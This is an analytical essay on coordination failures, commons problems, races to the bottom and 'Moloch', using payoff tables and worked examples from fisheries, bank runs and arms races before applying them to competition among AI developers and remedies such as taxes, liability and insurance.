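This works only if the benefits of cooperation go mainly to cooperators. If the fish farmers with filters had a lake to themselves, they would prosper while a lake full of polluters earned nothing. But they would lose this advantage if all the lakes drained into one another, just as countries that cut their greenhouse gas emissions cannot keep the benefit to themselves. Cooperation within a group can also make the group more dangerous to outsiders, as when a well-organised people conquers its neighbours.

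### Does competition destroy everything else?

The second premise requires extremely strong competition, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Moloch Hasn't Won* is rare. Economists call a market perfectly competitive if it has many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information and no barriers to entry or exit. People who despair about Moloch tend to reason as if the whole world worked this way. Zvi finds that most of the fourteen examples have turned out much better than the theory suggests. Dollar auctions are rare, most countries spend a moderate share of their income on defence, coffee growers don't keep poisoning their customers, and nearly all cells are healthy.

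Even perfect competition removes only the profit above what people could earn elsewhere, so it would not reduce everyone to bare survival. In Gordon's open fishery, boats join until none makes a profit, but the $20 a day that each boat costs to run could include a comfortable wage for the crew. Competition pushes wages down to subsistence only if the number of workers grows whenever pay rises above that level. Rats on an island may behave like that, but Nintil points out that people in rich countries do not, since they have fewer than two children per couple.

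Ruthless efficiency can also hurt a firm's chances of survival. Suppose a lean firm grows by 10 per cent in a normal year and loses half its value in a crisis, while a cautious one grows by 5 per cent and loses a tenth. With one crisis every ten years, the lean firm grows by 18 per cent in a decade and the cautious one by 40 per cent. With one crisis every twenty years, the lean firm does better. Selection can therefore favour firms that keep something in reserve, but only the kinds of reserve that help in a crisis, which may not include art and leisure.

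Zvi also suggests, though he admits he has not yet justified it, that people usually give up what they value to be seen doing it, and seldom because the sacrifice makes them more efficient. An employee might work through the night to look committed, for example, even if the extra hours produce nothing. If Zvi is right, employers could reduce the damage by no longer rewarding the display, without losing anything to their competitors.

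This is a good reply to people who think everything must already be getting worse, but a weaker one to Alexander, who named several restraints to explain why things are as good as they are. Zvi concedes that his optimism would not hold against artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, or against any other very powerful optimiser. AI workers that can be copied for the price of their hardware meet the condition that human workers don't, because the supply of these AI workers could grow until their pay barely covered their running costs.

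### Is there a force called Moloch?

A parody of Alexander's essay attacks the idea that Moloch causes anything. In it, a man blames Mot, the Canaanite god of death and drought, for every disease without a cure and every city without flying cars. Mot stands for a lack of technology. His friend objects that nothing is holding technology back, because people start without it and inventing it is hard. The man then asks why a lack of coordination should be any different.

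On this view, people have to invent ways to coordinate, just as they invent machines. The limited liability company, whose owners can lose only what they invested, let strangers pool their money on a scale that had been impractical before. Even when everybody can see a better arrangement, somebody has to negotiate the details, build trust and deal with unexpected faults. The arrangement also needs protection from people who would abuse it, since fascist and communist dictators came to power by praising unity.

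The parody is convincing about problems that only need a better arrangement. Hospitals with incompatible medical records, one of Alexander's examples of avoidable waste, need a common standard and years of tedious work. Calling the situation Moloch doesn't explain why nobody has done that work or show where to start.

It is less convincing about selection. Lacking wheels doesn't help a village take over its neighbours. But a cancer cell spreads because it has stopped cooperating with the rest of the body, and a firm that dumps its waste may expand because its costs are lower than its rivals'. In such cases, the lack of cooperation reproduces itself and can destroy existing cooperation. Selection is a cause in the ordinary sense, and naming the particular process would be more accurate than attributing the result to Moloch.

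### Does technology make the problem worse?

Technology has sometimes weakened the restraints on competition, but it has also had the opposite effect. Nintil notes that the Industrial Revolution took people out of the Malthusian trap, in which population grows until most people have barely enough to live on. Output grew faster than the population, though nobody planned this as a way out, and people later chose to have smaller families. Pollution monitors also make agreements easier to enforce.

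The premise is therefore too general. Alexander's argument is stronger for the particular technologies that would let competitors multiply quickly or do without workers, customers and voters. Ricón replies that laws could protect people's rights among copied minds as they do now, and that designers could build a superintelligence to respect those rights. Both are possible, but he calls the second hard and says he will not try to solve either problem. Ricón thinks people are mostly safe from Moloch until these technologies arrive, so he and Alexander disagree less here than the title of his reply suggests.

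### Does coordination require a single ruler?

Alexander arrives at his gardener through an argument about monarchy. He says that a monarch has won every competition and so is free to act for the good of all, though he admits that the result may be a Stalin. Real monarchs lack this freedom because they need generals and officials to keep them in power and must compete with other states. Ricón therefore argues that only a monarch of the whole world would fit the description. Alexander accepts much of this, since he warns that any well-run country is still exposed to foreign armies and competitors.

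It doesn't follow that one power must govern everything. The fishers of Alanya assign fishing sites by lot and catch cheats themselves, and the global minimum tax lets other countries collect the tax that a low-tax country doesn't. Ricón would prefer many overlapping institutions of this kind, each suited to a particular resource. The parody of Alexander's essay also rejects his assumption that more coordination means more power in one place.

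These objections refute the premise as Alexander states it, but he is right that outsiders limit what local institutions can do. Their rules have to bind anyone who could gain by ignoring them, including competitors who don't exist yet. The fishers of Alanya would be in trouble if a fleet from elsewhere could ignore their lottery. A world ruler could keep such a fleet out, but if the ruler's values were bad, nobody would have the power to replace it.

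## How to tell the four apart

Four questions separate a coordination failure in the narrow sense, a commons problem, a race to the bottom and Moloch:

1. Would a party restrain itself if it were sure that the others would?
2. Does the gain from defecting come out of a rival's share?
3. Does a party that restrains itself merely end up worse off, or does a less restrained one take its place?
4. Do the parties who decide bear the harm, or do outsiders?

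| | Restraint if sure of the others? | Gain at a rival's expense? | What happens to a party that restrains itself alone | Who bears the harm | Matching remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination failure (narrow sense)** | Yes | No | Worse off | Mostly the parties | Assurance and verification |
| **Commons problem** | No | No | Worse off | The parties, outsiders or both | A price, a quota or ownership |
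| **Race to the bottom** | No | Yes | Loses business or position, but may survive | The parties, outsiders or both | A floor that binds all rivals and new entrants |
| **Moloch** | Some would, but they don't last | Usually | Others replace it | Potentially everyone | A change in what competition rewards |

A promise is weak evidence that a party would match the others' restraint. Its past behavior when it could see the others holding back is more informative.

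The answer to the last question shows whether the parties have a reason to fix the problem themselves or will need outside pressure. It doesn't help much in choosing a label, because any of the four can hurt bystanders.

### One payoff table, two problems

Suppose two fish farms share a lake, and each earns $3,000 a month with its filter running. A farm that switches its filter off saves $3,000, but its waste costs each farm $2,000. Elsewhere, two boatyards each earn $3,000 a month while they carry out full safety checks. A yard that skips the checks finishes sooner and takes $2,000 of business from the other, but accidents cost it $1,000 more than it saves on checks. A farm or yard then earns the following, in thousands of dollars:

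| | The other restrains | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrains** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defects** | 4 | 2 |

Both pairs are in the same prisoner's dilemma, and a fine of more than $1,000 on each defector would solve it. But a farm alone on the lake would still switch off its filter, since it saves $3,000 and loses $2,000. A yard without a rival would do the full checks, because skipping them would only cost it money.

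The fine also has to apply more widely for the boatyards than for the farms. The farms can ignore a polluter on another lake, but a third boatyard that escapes the fine can take customers from the other two.

### Bank runs

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a numerical example of a bank run. A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank invests the money in assets that return $2 per dollar if it waits but only $1 if it sells early. It pays $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what remains among those who wait. Twenty-five depositors turn out to need their money early, and the other 75 can choose whether to wait.

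| Share who withdraw early | Payment for withdrawing | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 50% | $1.28 | $1.44 |
| 56.25% | $1.28 | $1.28 |
| 70% | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 100% | $1.28 for the first 78, almost nothing for the rest | – |

A depositor who can wait should do so unless they expect more than 56.25 per cent to withdraw. The run is therefore a coordination failure in the narrow sense, and the remedy is assurance. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that government deposit insurance can rule out such runs. In this example, guaranteeing $1.30 to everyone who waits would cost nothing, because all 75 would then wait and receive $1.81. Outsiders also benefit from the guarantee, since a run forces the bank to recall loans and interrupts its borrowers' work.

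If the bank's investments have gone bad and will be worth only $1.20 for each dollar, the depositors face a prisoner's dilemma. Even if only 25 people withdraw, the others get about $1.09 by waiting, so each of them does better to withdraw whatever the others do. If all 100 withdraw, they get $1 each on average. The same guarantee would now cost the guarantor about $16. The queue outside the bank looks the same in both cases, so a regulator has to examine the bank's books to tell them apart.

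### Boats racing for a shared quota

If anyone may catch as much as they like, boats deplete the stock, which is a commons problem. A limit on the total catch can protect the fish, but it leaves the boats competing for shares of a fixed amount. Suppose ten equal boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes. If one owner doubles a boat's catching power, its catch rises from 100 tonnes to 182, and the other nine get 91 each. If every owner does the same, each boat catches 100 tonnes again and the season is half as long.

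The Alaskan halibut fishery had scientific catch limits from the early twentieth century. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018) reports that its season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing each other for two or three days. In the last hours of a one-day season, boats were so full that only inches of hull showed above the water (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

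*Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) describes this race as a form of the tragedy of the commons. That fits how the race starts, since nobody owns the fish until they catch them. But once the total catch is fixed, each boat gains at the others' expense. Owners are in an arms race over engines and gear, and crews are in a race to the bottom over safety. *Slowing the race to fish*, an accompanying article by the same three economists, says that a limit on the total catch does not remove the incentive to race and can strengthen it.

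A minimum safety standard would help the crews, but owners could still compete in other ways. From 1995, Alaska instead gave each quota holder a share of the halibut catch, so a faster boat no longer took fish from anyone else. In *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*, Birkenbach and her colleagues compared 39 American fisheries that adopted such shares with similar ones that did not. With shares, fishers took about a month longer on average to land 80 per cent of the catch. The season became shorter in a few fisheries, which tended to involve cheaper species caught alongside others. Birkenbach suggests that crews hurried through these to leave time for more valuable fish.

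The shares also affected people outside the race. In Alaska they moved income from fish processors to fishers, and Kotlarov notes that researchers have cited them as contributing to the decline of remote fishing communities.

### Doping and nuclear arms

An athlete who wins by doping displaces another, because the number of medals is fixed. Someone who would dope even against clean rivals is in a race, and the rivals' promise to stay clean only makes doping more rewarding. Others may dope only because they think everybody does, and would stop if they were sure the rest had stopped. A sport may well contain both types. A ban with reliable tests deters athletes who want an edge and reassures those who only want to keep up.

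A doping ban is harder to enforce than a helmet rule because a referee can see a missing helmet, but only a test can reveal a drug. If coaches choose squads purely by results, the case also involves selection. Clean athletes may drop out long before they reach a championship, so testing only there would come too late for them.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the former poker player Liv Boeree describes military arms races as Moloch, with each country spending more because it fears its enemies are doing the same. The label fits nuclear arms only loosely, because a nuclear power that falls behind may be less secure but can survive for decades without a better-armed state taking its place.

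The right remedy depends on what the governments want. If each would give up its weapons once it was sure the others had, they have a coordination failure, and inspection alone may be enough. If each would rather be the only one armed, inspection helps only when a cheat can expect retaliation, such as rearmament by the others. If each prefers an armed standoff, they are in deadlock over disarmament, although they may still agree on measures against accidental war. Any limit also has to cover third countries that could catch up. A war would harm countries that have no nuclear weapons and no say in the arrangement, so one that satisfies the nuclear powers may not be good enough for everyone else.

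### Space debris and second incomes

Dasdan (2025) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that debris from launches threatens all satellites, yet each operator gains by launching no matter what the others do. Orbit is therefore a shared dumping ground. An operator would save money by leaving a dead satellite there even if it had no competitors, so "commons problem" is the best label.

A price fits this case, such as a deposit that an operator pays before launch and gets back after removing the satellite. Dasdan points out that international space law has no means of enforcement, so national governments would have to collect the money. If operators can launch from whichever country asks for the smallest deposit, those governments may end up in a race to the bottom. A large country could partly avoid this by requiring the deposit from every operator that sells services to its residents, much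 as California applied its exhaust limits to every car sold there.

Alexander's families who take a second job to outbid others for houses near good schools are in positional competition. But this explains only part of why couples have two incomes. Many people would want the second job even if no other family had one, because they like the work or want things whose value doesn't depend on what the neighbours have. Suppose the job brings in $30,000 and the family spends $10,000 of it on a higher price for the same house. Only that $10,000 is lost to the bidding. A limit on working hours could stop the bidding, but would also cost the family much of the other $20,000. Improving the other schools would give families less reason to outbid each other and leave them free to work as much as they like.

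### The Tragedy Index

Dasdan's working paper puts commons tragedies, security dilemmas, bank runs and seven other cases under one definition. A "structural tragedy" has five conditions:

- Several parties decide independently.
- Each chooses between restraint and defection, and defection harms the others.
- Defection pays more whatever the others do.
- Everyone prefers universal restraint to universal defection.
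- Something prevents enforcement, such as the lack of a central authority or of any way to check compliance.

This is a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, plus a barrier to enforcement. Dasdan proves that universal defection is the only equilibrium under these conditions and that it persists. The proof of persistence adds little, because the conditions already assume that nobody can enforce a better outcome.

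To compare cases, Dasdan rates the intensity of each condition as absent (0), low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). The Tragedy Index is the fifth root of the product of the five ratings.

| | Number of parties | Harm to others | Pressure to defect | Collective loss | Enforcement difficulty | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey helmets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 16 |
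| Bank runs | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear arms | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Transformative AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,981 |

Dasdan claims that governing transformative AI is "orders-of-magnitude" harder than dealing with nuclear weapons or bank runs. On his index, it is only about four times as hard, and that figure depends on the scale. AI would score about 1.5 times as high as nuclear arms if each step from low to extreme doubled the rating instead of multiplying it by ten, and 16 times as high if each step multiplied it by a hundred. Dasdan acknowledges that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary and presents the index, which uses ratings based on his own judgment, as a heuristic.

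Bank runs don't belong on the list, at least when the bank is sound. Dasdan says that a depositor gains by withdrawing "if others might withdraw", but his dominance condition requires a gain whatever the others do. In Diamond's example, if only those who need their money withdraw, a patient depositor gets $1.81 by waiting and $1.28 by withdrawing. Dasdan notes in his proof that without dominance, universal restraint may also be an equilibrium, so the tragedy is no longer inevitable. The pressure to defect should therefore count as absent, which would lower the index for bank runs from 1,000 to 0. Dasdan credits deposit insurance with removing the dominance condition, but runs on sound banks don't meet that condition even without insurance.

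The five conditions can still show where to intervene, since removing any one of them ends the tragedy. But they don't cover whether a defector takes anything from a rival. The fish farms and the boatyards would therefore get the same diagnosis, although an exempt newcomer would undo a rule for the boatyards and might not matter to the farms. Dasdan mentions bankruptcy and elimination, but mainly as threats that push the parties to defect, and no condition covers who replaces the losers.

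### Moloch games

*Moloch games*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formal definition by renaming what game theorists call potential games. A game qualifies if there is a single function U of the outcome that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. In symbols:

uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s) = U(a, s) − U(b, s)

Here uᵢ is the payoff of player i, a and b are any two of that player's strategies, and s is what the others do. The post calls U "the Moloch's utility function" because players pursuing their own payoffs behave as if jointly trying to raise U. A looser version requires only that U and the player's payoff move in the same direction.

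To find U for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, we can set U to 0 for mutual defection. If A switches to restraint, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0, so U falls by 1, to −1. If B then switches too, B's payoff falls from 5 to 3, so U falls by another 2, to −3.

| | Both defect | One defects | Neither defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Assurance game (4, 3, 2, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
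| Assurance game (6, 3, 2, 0) | 0 | −2 | 1 |

At an equilibrium, no single player can raise U by switching. The prisoner's dilemma has one such outcome and each assurance game has two. In the assurance games, U is higher at the risk-dominant equilibrium. That equilibrium is mutual defection when the payoff for mutual restraint is 4, and mutual restraint when the payoff is 6. So U gives some information about which equilibrium is safer to play.

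One commenter objected that the definition includes outcomes nobody regrets. If mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gave each player 6 instead of 1, the game would still qualify, even though both players would get their favourite outcome. The post's author replied that describing what a group's behaviour tends towards is the more basic task, and that whether this is bad for its members is a separate question. The commenter agreed that this was worth describing but wanted to reserve the word Moloch for the bad cases. That seems right, since potential games already have a name. Adding a requirement that everyone prefer some other outcome could meet the objection.

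Even with that change, the players would stay the same, so the definition would miss selection. Another post, *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, includes selection by using an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, in which members of a large population meet in random pairs and those with higher payoffs have more offspring. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if a share x of the population shows restraint, those members earn 3x on average and defectors earn 1 + 4x. Defectors always earn more, so they spread. If they start out rare, the average payoff falls from nearly 3 towards 1 as they take over.

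## Is AI risk like pollution?

AI developers may have the same incentives as polluters. A developer that releases a powerful system early earns most of the profit, while everyone bears the risk that the system causes a catastrophe. If so, developers will take more risk than the world would choose, even if none of them is unusually careless.

### How much risk a firm accepts

Suppose a firm can launch a system that will either succeed or end in disaster. The firm values success at 100 and counts its own ruin as a loss of 100, so it expects to gain from launching if the chance of disaster is below 50 per cent. Outsiders would lose 9,900 in a disaster. If their losses are included, the launch is worthwhile only when the chance is below about 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the firm expects to gain 80 and outsiders expect to lose 990.

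Caring about humanity doesn't necessarily close this gap. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks*, from AI Impacts, notes that the personal cost of such a risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about the future. For example, someone who would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of death for $10,000 would accept it for a $1 million bonus. Compensating all 8 billion people exposed to that risk at the same $10,000 rate would cost $80 trillion.

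So far the example ignores what outsiders gain from success, such as new medicines and cheaper goods. A party that gains G from success and loses L in a disaster should accept a risk of up to G/(G + L). Adding outsiders' gains gives these limits:

| Outsiders' gain from success | Highest risk the firm accepts | Highest risk worthwhile for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 900 | 50% | 9% |
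| 9,900 | 50% | 50% |

If outsiders gained more than 9,900, the firm would be too cautious. The argument from pollution therefore holds only if the risk is worldwide and the firm's gains are larger, relative to its losses, than other people's.

### Do private and social interests diverge?

In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nate Sharpe called the pressure to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "powerful coordination problem", using the term broadly. He wrote that everyone might privately agree that racing is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead.

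Matthew Barnett disputed this in the comments, arguing that a factory can dump its waste on other people, but an AI company cannot confine extinction to others because its own engineers and investors would die too. He thinks the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach people far beyond the company that builds advanced AI first. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs faster growth against a one-time chance of extinction. On this view, companies hurry because they think the risk is low or the benefits are large, and people who want them to slow down disagree with them about the facts.

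Barnett thinks the world is close to the last row of the table. Engineers and investors would die in a disaster, but that doesn't show that he's right, since the firm in the example also loses everything in one. His point about shared benefits matters more. A healthy founder may earn billions that nobody else gets, but a patient with an incurable disease may have more to gain from faster medical research and fewer years to lose.

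Carl Shulman, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that competition makes private interests diverge from social ones even when the disaster would kill everyone. Each company or state considers "only the increment of risk over their competitor". A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its rivals earn margins of 50 per cent. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with very powerful AI. Shulman says that OpenAI was founded partly because Elon Musk feared that Google's leaders would control such AI.

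Suppose two firms have an even chance of winning a prize of 100 if they take equal risks. The loser gets nothing, a disaster costs each of them 100, and the higher of their two risk levels applies to both. If going one percentage point above the rival raises a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent, the firms will keep raising their risk levels until the risk reaches 24 per cent. Each then expects to gain 14, compared with 50 if neither had taken any risk. The firms end up worse off even though the calculation leaves out any harm to outsiders.

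A firm without a rival would take no risk in this example, so Shulman's reply describes a race to the bottom rather than a commons problem.

One firm's decision to quit may barely reduce the total risk, even when there are few firms. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* counts only three to ten leading developers, which suggests that each contributes between a tenth and a third of the total risk, but a commenter gives a counterexample. Suppose three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building AI that could kill everyone, and only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe. The first to build it decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is then about 89 per cent, and it falls only to 86 per cent if one developer quits. Each can truthfully say that quitting would achieve little, although the risk would disappear if all three quit.

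Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a more general version of this contest. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but the loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the risk of a catastrophe that hits them all. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a player gains nothing by keeping its own, so having no restrictions at all is always an equilibrium. Whether a safer equilibrium also exists depends only on the player who values winning most. If a small advantage is very likely to decide the contest, no safer equilibrium exists, even when every player would lose far more from the catastrophe than it would gain from winning.

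More polluters usually mean more pollution, but Polborn finds that two rivals can be more dangerous than many, because a slightly looser restriction is less likely to change who wins when there are many rivals. In his formula, if the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the pressure to loosen restrictions is more than two and a half times as strong with two rivals as with ten. He assumes that all the technologies become dangerous at the same unknown point, so ten equally restricted projects are no riskier than one. If each of the ten instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be almost 10 per cent.

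Barnett later accepted that competition could lead companies to take more risk than they otherwise would. He doubted that the effect was strong enough to make the present pace much faster than is best for society, and he pointed out that export controls, tariffs and regulation also slow development. He argued that companies that want everyone to slow down should be lobbying for rules that require it, and in May 2025 he knew of none that were. This test can mislead, because a company may support strict rules that would hurt its rivals more, or oppose them because it expects foreign rivals to escape them.

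### The best pace for society

Developing technology more slowly isn't always safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes *state risk*, which comes from having a certain level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing new technology.

State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. Suppose people know how to engineer deadly viruses but cannot yet detect them quickly, and this creates a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction each year. The total risk is about 10 per cent if good defences take 20 years to develop, and about 5 per cent if they take 10. If progress stopped for good at this stage, extinction would be certain in the long run.

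Transition risk includes what might happen when someone switches on an AI system whose effects are unknown. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the risk per year as

δ = Ȧ^ζ · f(A, x)

Here Ȧ is the speed of technological progress, A is the level of technology, and x is safety policy. The exponent ζ measures how strongly the risk depends on speed. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total doesn't change. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes the yearly risk four times as high for half as long, so a total risk of 5 per cent becomes about 10 per cent. An exponent above 1 is plausible for AI if researchers need time to learn from one system before they build the next.

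Growth can also make people safer by making them richer, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that transition risk can set an upper limit on that rate.

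These results give only limited support to the present pace of AI development. They concern faster progress in all technologies together and, according to the 2024 version of the paper, don't apply if only some technologies speed up. AI that improves twice as fast while safety research continues at its old speed could be more dangerous. The optimistic conclusions also depend largely on a planner who sets safety policy for the whole society, and a commons problem has no such planner. A commenter in an earlier forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that the fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become.

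Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in return for the growth that transformative AI might bring. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to build transformative AI if some risk remained. The answer changes if extra wealth can increase wellbeing without limit, as in one of Jones's models, because a large enough gain can then outweigh the risk of extinction. Barnett's appeal to Jones therefore depends on a contested assumption about how much people would benefit from enormous wealth. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But they compare whole scenarios, so their result doesn't show how fast development should go.

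### Where the comparison with pollution fails

Pollution usually hurts other people from the start, but the LessWrong post *AI development is a tragedy of the commons* accepts that one company's better AI probably makes many other people richer, up to a critical point. Outsiders may therefore welcome each new system until one causes a disaster. A reply to the post notes that nobody can measure the resource AI developers are supposedly using up, so governments can't sell shares of it as they sell fishing quotas.

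The harm may also come only once and be irreversible. Fikri Pitsuwan models generations that each decide whether to experiment with a risky technology. In the model, they experiment too much because the benefits are private but the harm is public, and each safe experiment encourages the next. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one causes a catastrophe in half of all trials. The first trial carries a 5 per cent risk. If it goes well, the second carries only 2.6 per cent, so someone who would have refused to run the first trial may run the second. The lower estimate is correct, but each trial still adds to the total risk of catastrophe.

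Only a few developers can build the most powerful systems, which makes them easier to monitor and bring to an agreement than millions of polluters. But partial cooperation could help less with AI. If half of a river's factories install filters, they remove about half of the waste, whereas most of the risk from AI could remain even if half of the developers showed restraint, as in the example with three developers.

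### The payoff tables for AI and climate change

Developers have another reason to cooperate that many polluters lack, since they would suffer from the disaster themselves. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, considers whether this is enough. Its tables rank each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for player A, player B and humanity, in that order. This is the table for AGI:

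| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

The post argues that climate change and overfishing begin as prisoner's dilemmas but become assurance games as the damage grows, while AGI remains a prisoner's dilemma. It sees a special conflict in the top left cell of the AGI table, where humanity gets its best outcome but the players don't. But the post's short-term table for climate change differs only in giving humanity a 3 in that cell. Since 3 is still humanity's best outcome and the numbers are only rankings, the two tables describe the same game.

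The argument therefore depends on whether the game changes later. The post gives three reasons why AGI might not follow the usual pattern: using AI doesn't deplete anything, one round may decide the contest, and rivals can't easily see the damage. These differences are real, but the post is too optimistic about the climate, because greater damage doesn't by itself make it worthwhile for a country to cut emissions alone. The post may also be too pessimistic about AI. Developers currently release one model after another, so they have repeated chances to respond to each other.

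The post itself offers a better counterargument, that winning the race is only worthwhile if the winner can control what it builds. We can add this risk to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by assuming that if anyone races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both players with −5.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
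|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.8 | −1.5 | Assurance game |

Above 20 per cent, a player who expects the other to hold back does better to hold back too. Fear of disaster can therefore make an agreement much easier to keep, but only if both players share that fear. If A puts the chance at 10 per cent and B puts it at 30, A races whatever B does. B would rather they both held back, but it races too, because holding back alone is even worse. Convincing evidence of danger could do more to prevent this race than a promise would.

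### Taxes, liability and insurance

The usual remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the harm. In the first example, each percentage point of risk costs outsiders 99. If the firm had to pay that amount before launching, it would launch only when the risk was below about 1 per cent. A government can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide, but it has no comparable way to measure the risk of an AI disaster. It could tax something easier to measure, such as computing power, but a careful developer would then pay as much as a reckless one that used the same amount.

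Even a tax far below the full harm could stop a race. In the example with two competing firms, the first point of risk is worth 0.48 to the firm that takes it, so a charge of 0.5 per point on both firms would keep the risk at zero.

Liability makes a firm pay after the harm has happened, which works badly for the largest disasters. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* gives the example of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening. Preventing it is worth $500 million to society, but a firm that can lose at most $400 billion would pay only $40 million to prevent it, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest of its debt. The prospect of damages gives the firm no extra reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy it anyway, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

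Liability can do more if large and small accidents have the same causes. Suppose the same carelessness causes, on average, a hundred smaller accidents for every $5 trillion catastrophe. Adding $50 billion to the damages for each smaller accident would make a firm's expected payments cover the catastrophe too, and a firm worth $400 billion could pay the extra $50 billion at least a few times. This would not help if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

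Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay in advance and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the firm's safety work, since the insurer wants to avoid losses. But insurers can also go bankrupt. If they had $1 trillion between them to cover the same event, their expected loss would be only $100 million, so they could charge a fifth of the proper premium and still break even. For the worst disasters, a government would have to set the charge or require safety measures directly, and do so for every developer capable of causing such a disaster.

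## Is AI development a race to the bottom on safety?

The first formal models of AI competition describe a race to the bottom, in which developers neglect safety to finish ahead of each other. In a model from September 2026, however, the outcome depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two developers may both profit from a reckless race, slow down if each trusts the other to do the same, or slow down simply to protect their own profits.

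### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. Enmity runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

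Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory. But if it wins, its AI is also more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

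s = µ/(en)

With two teams, full enmity and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. The race ends in disaster half the time, and each team expects a payoff of 0.25. If a rule required both to choose full safety, each would expect 0.5.

This is a race to the bottom. A team without rivals would choose full safety, but a team with a rival cuts its safety level even if it is certain that the rival will not. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for better-informed teams, which produce these chances of disaster:

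| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between the teams makes the race safer. So does a higher µ, because differences in capability then count for more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and two teams that learn they are nearly equal both cut safety to get ahead.

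More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. A large field is then likely to include a very capable team that can win without skimping on safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five.

### When a small lead decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same kind of contest, this time between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

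e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how *decisive* the race is. Suppose two equally capable states start at full safety and one of them lowers its safety level to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent if m is 1, and to 73 per cent if m is 10.

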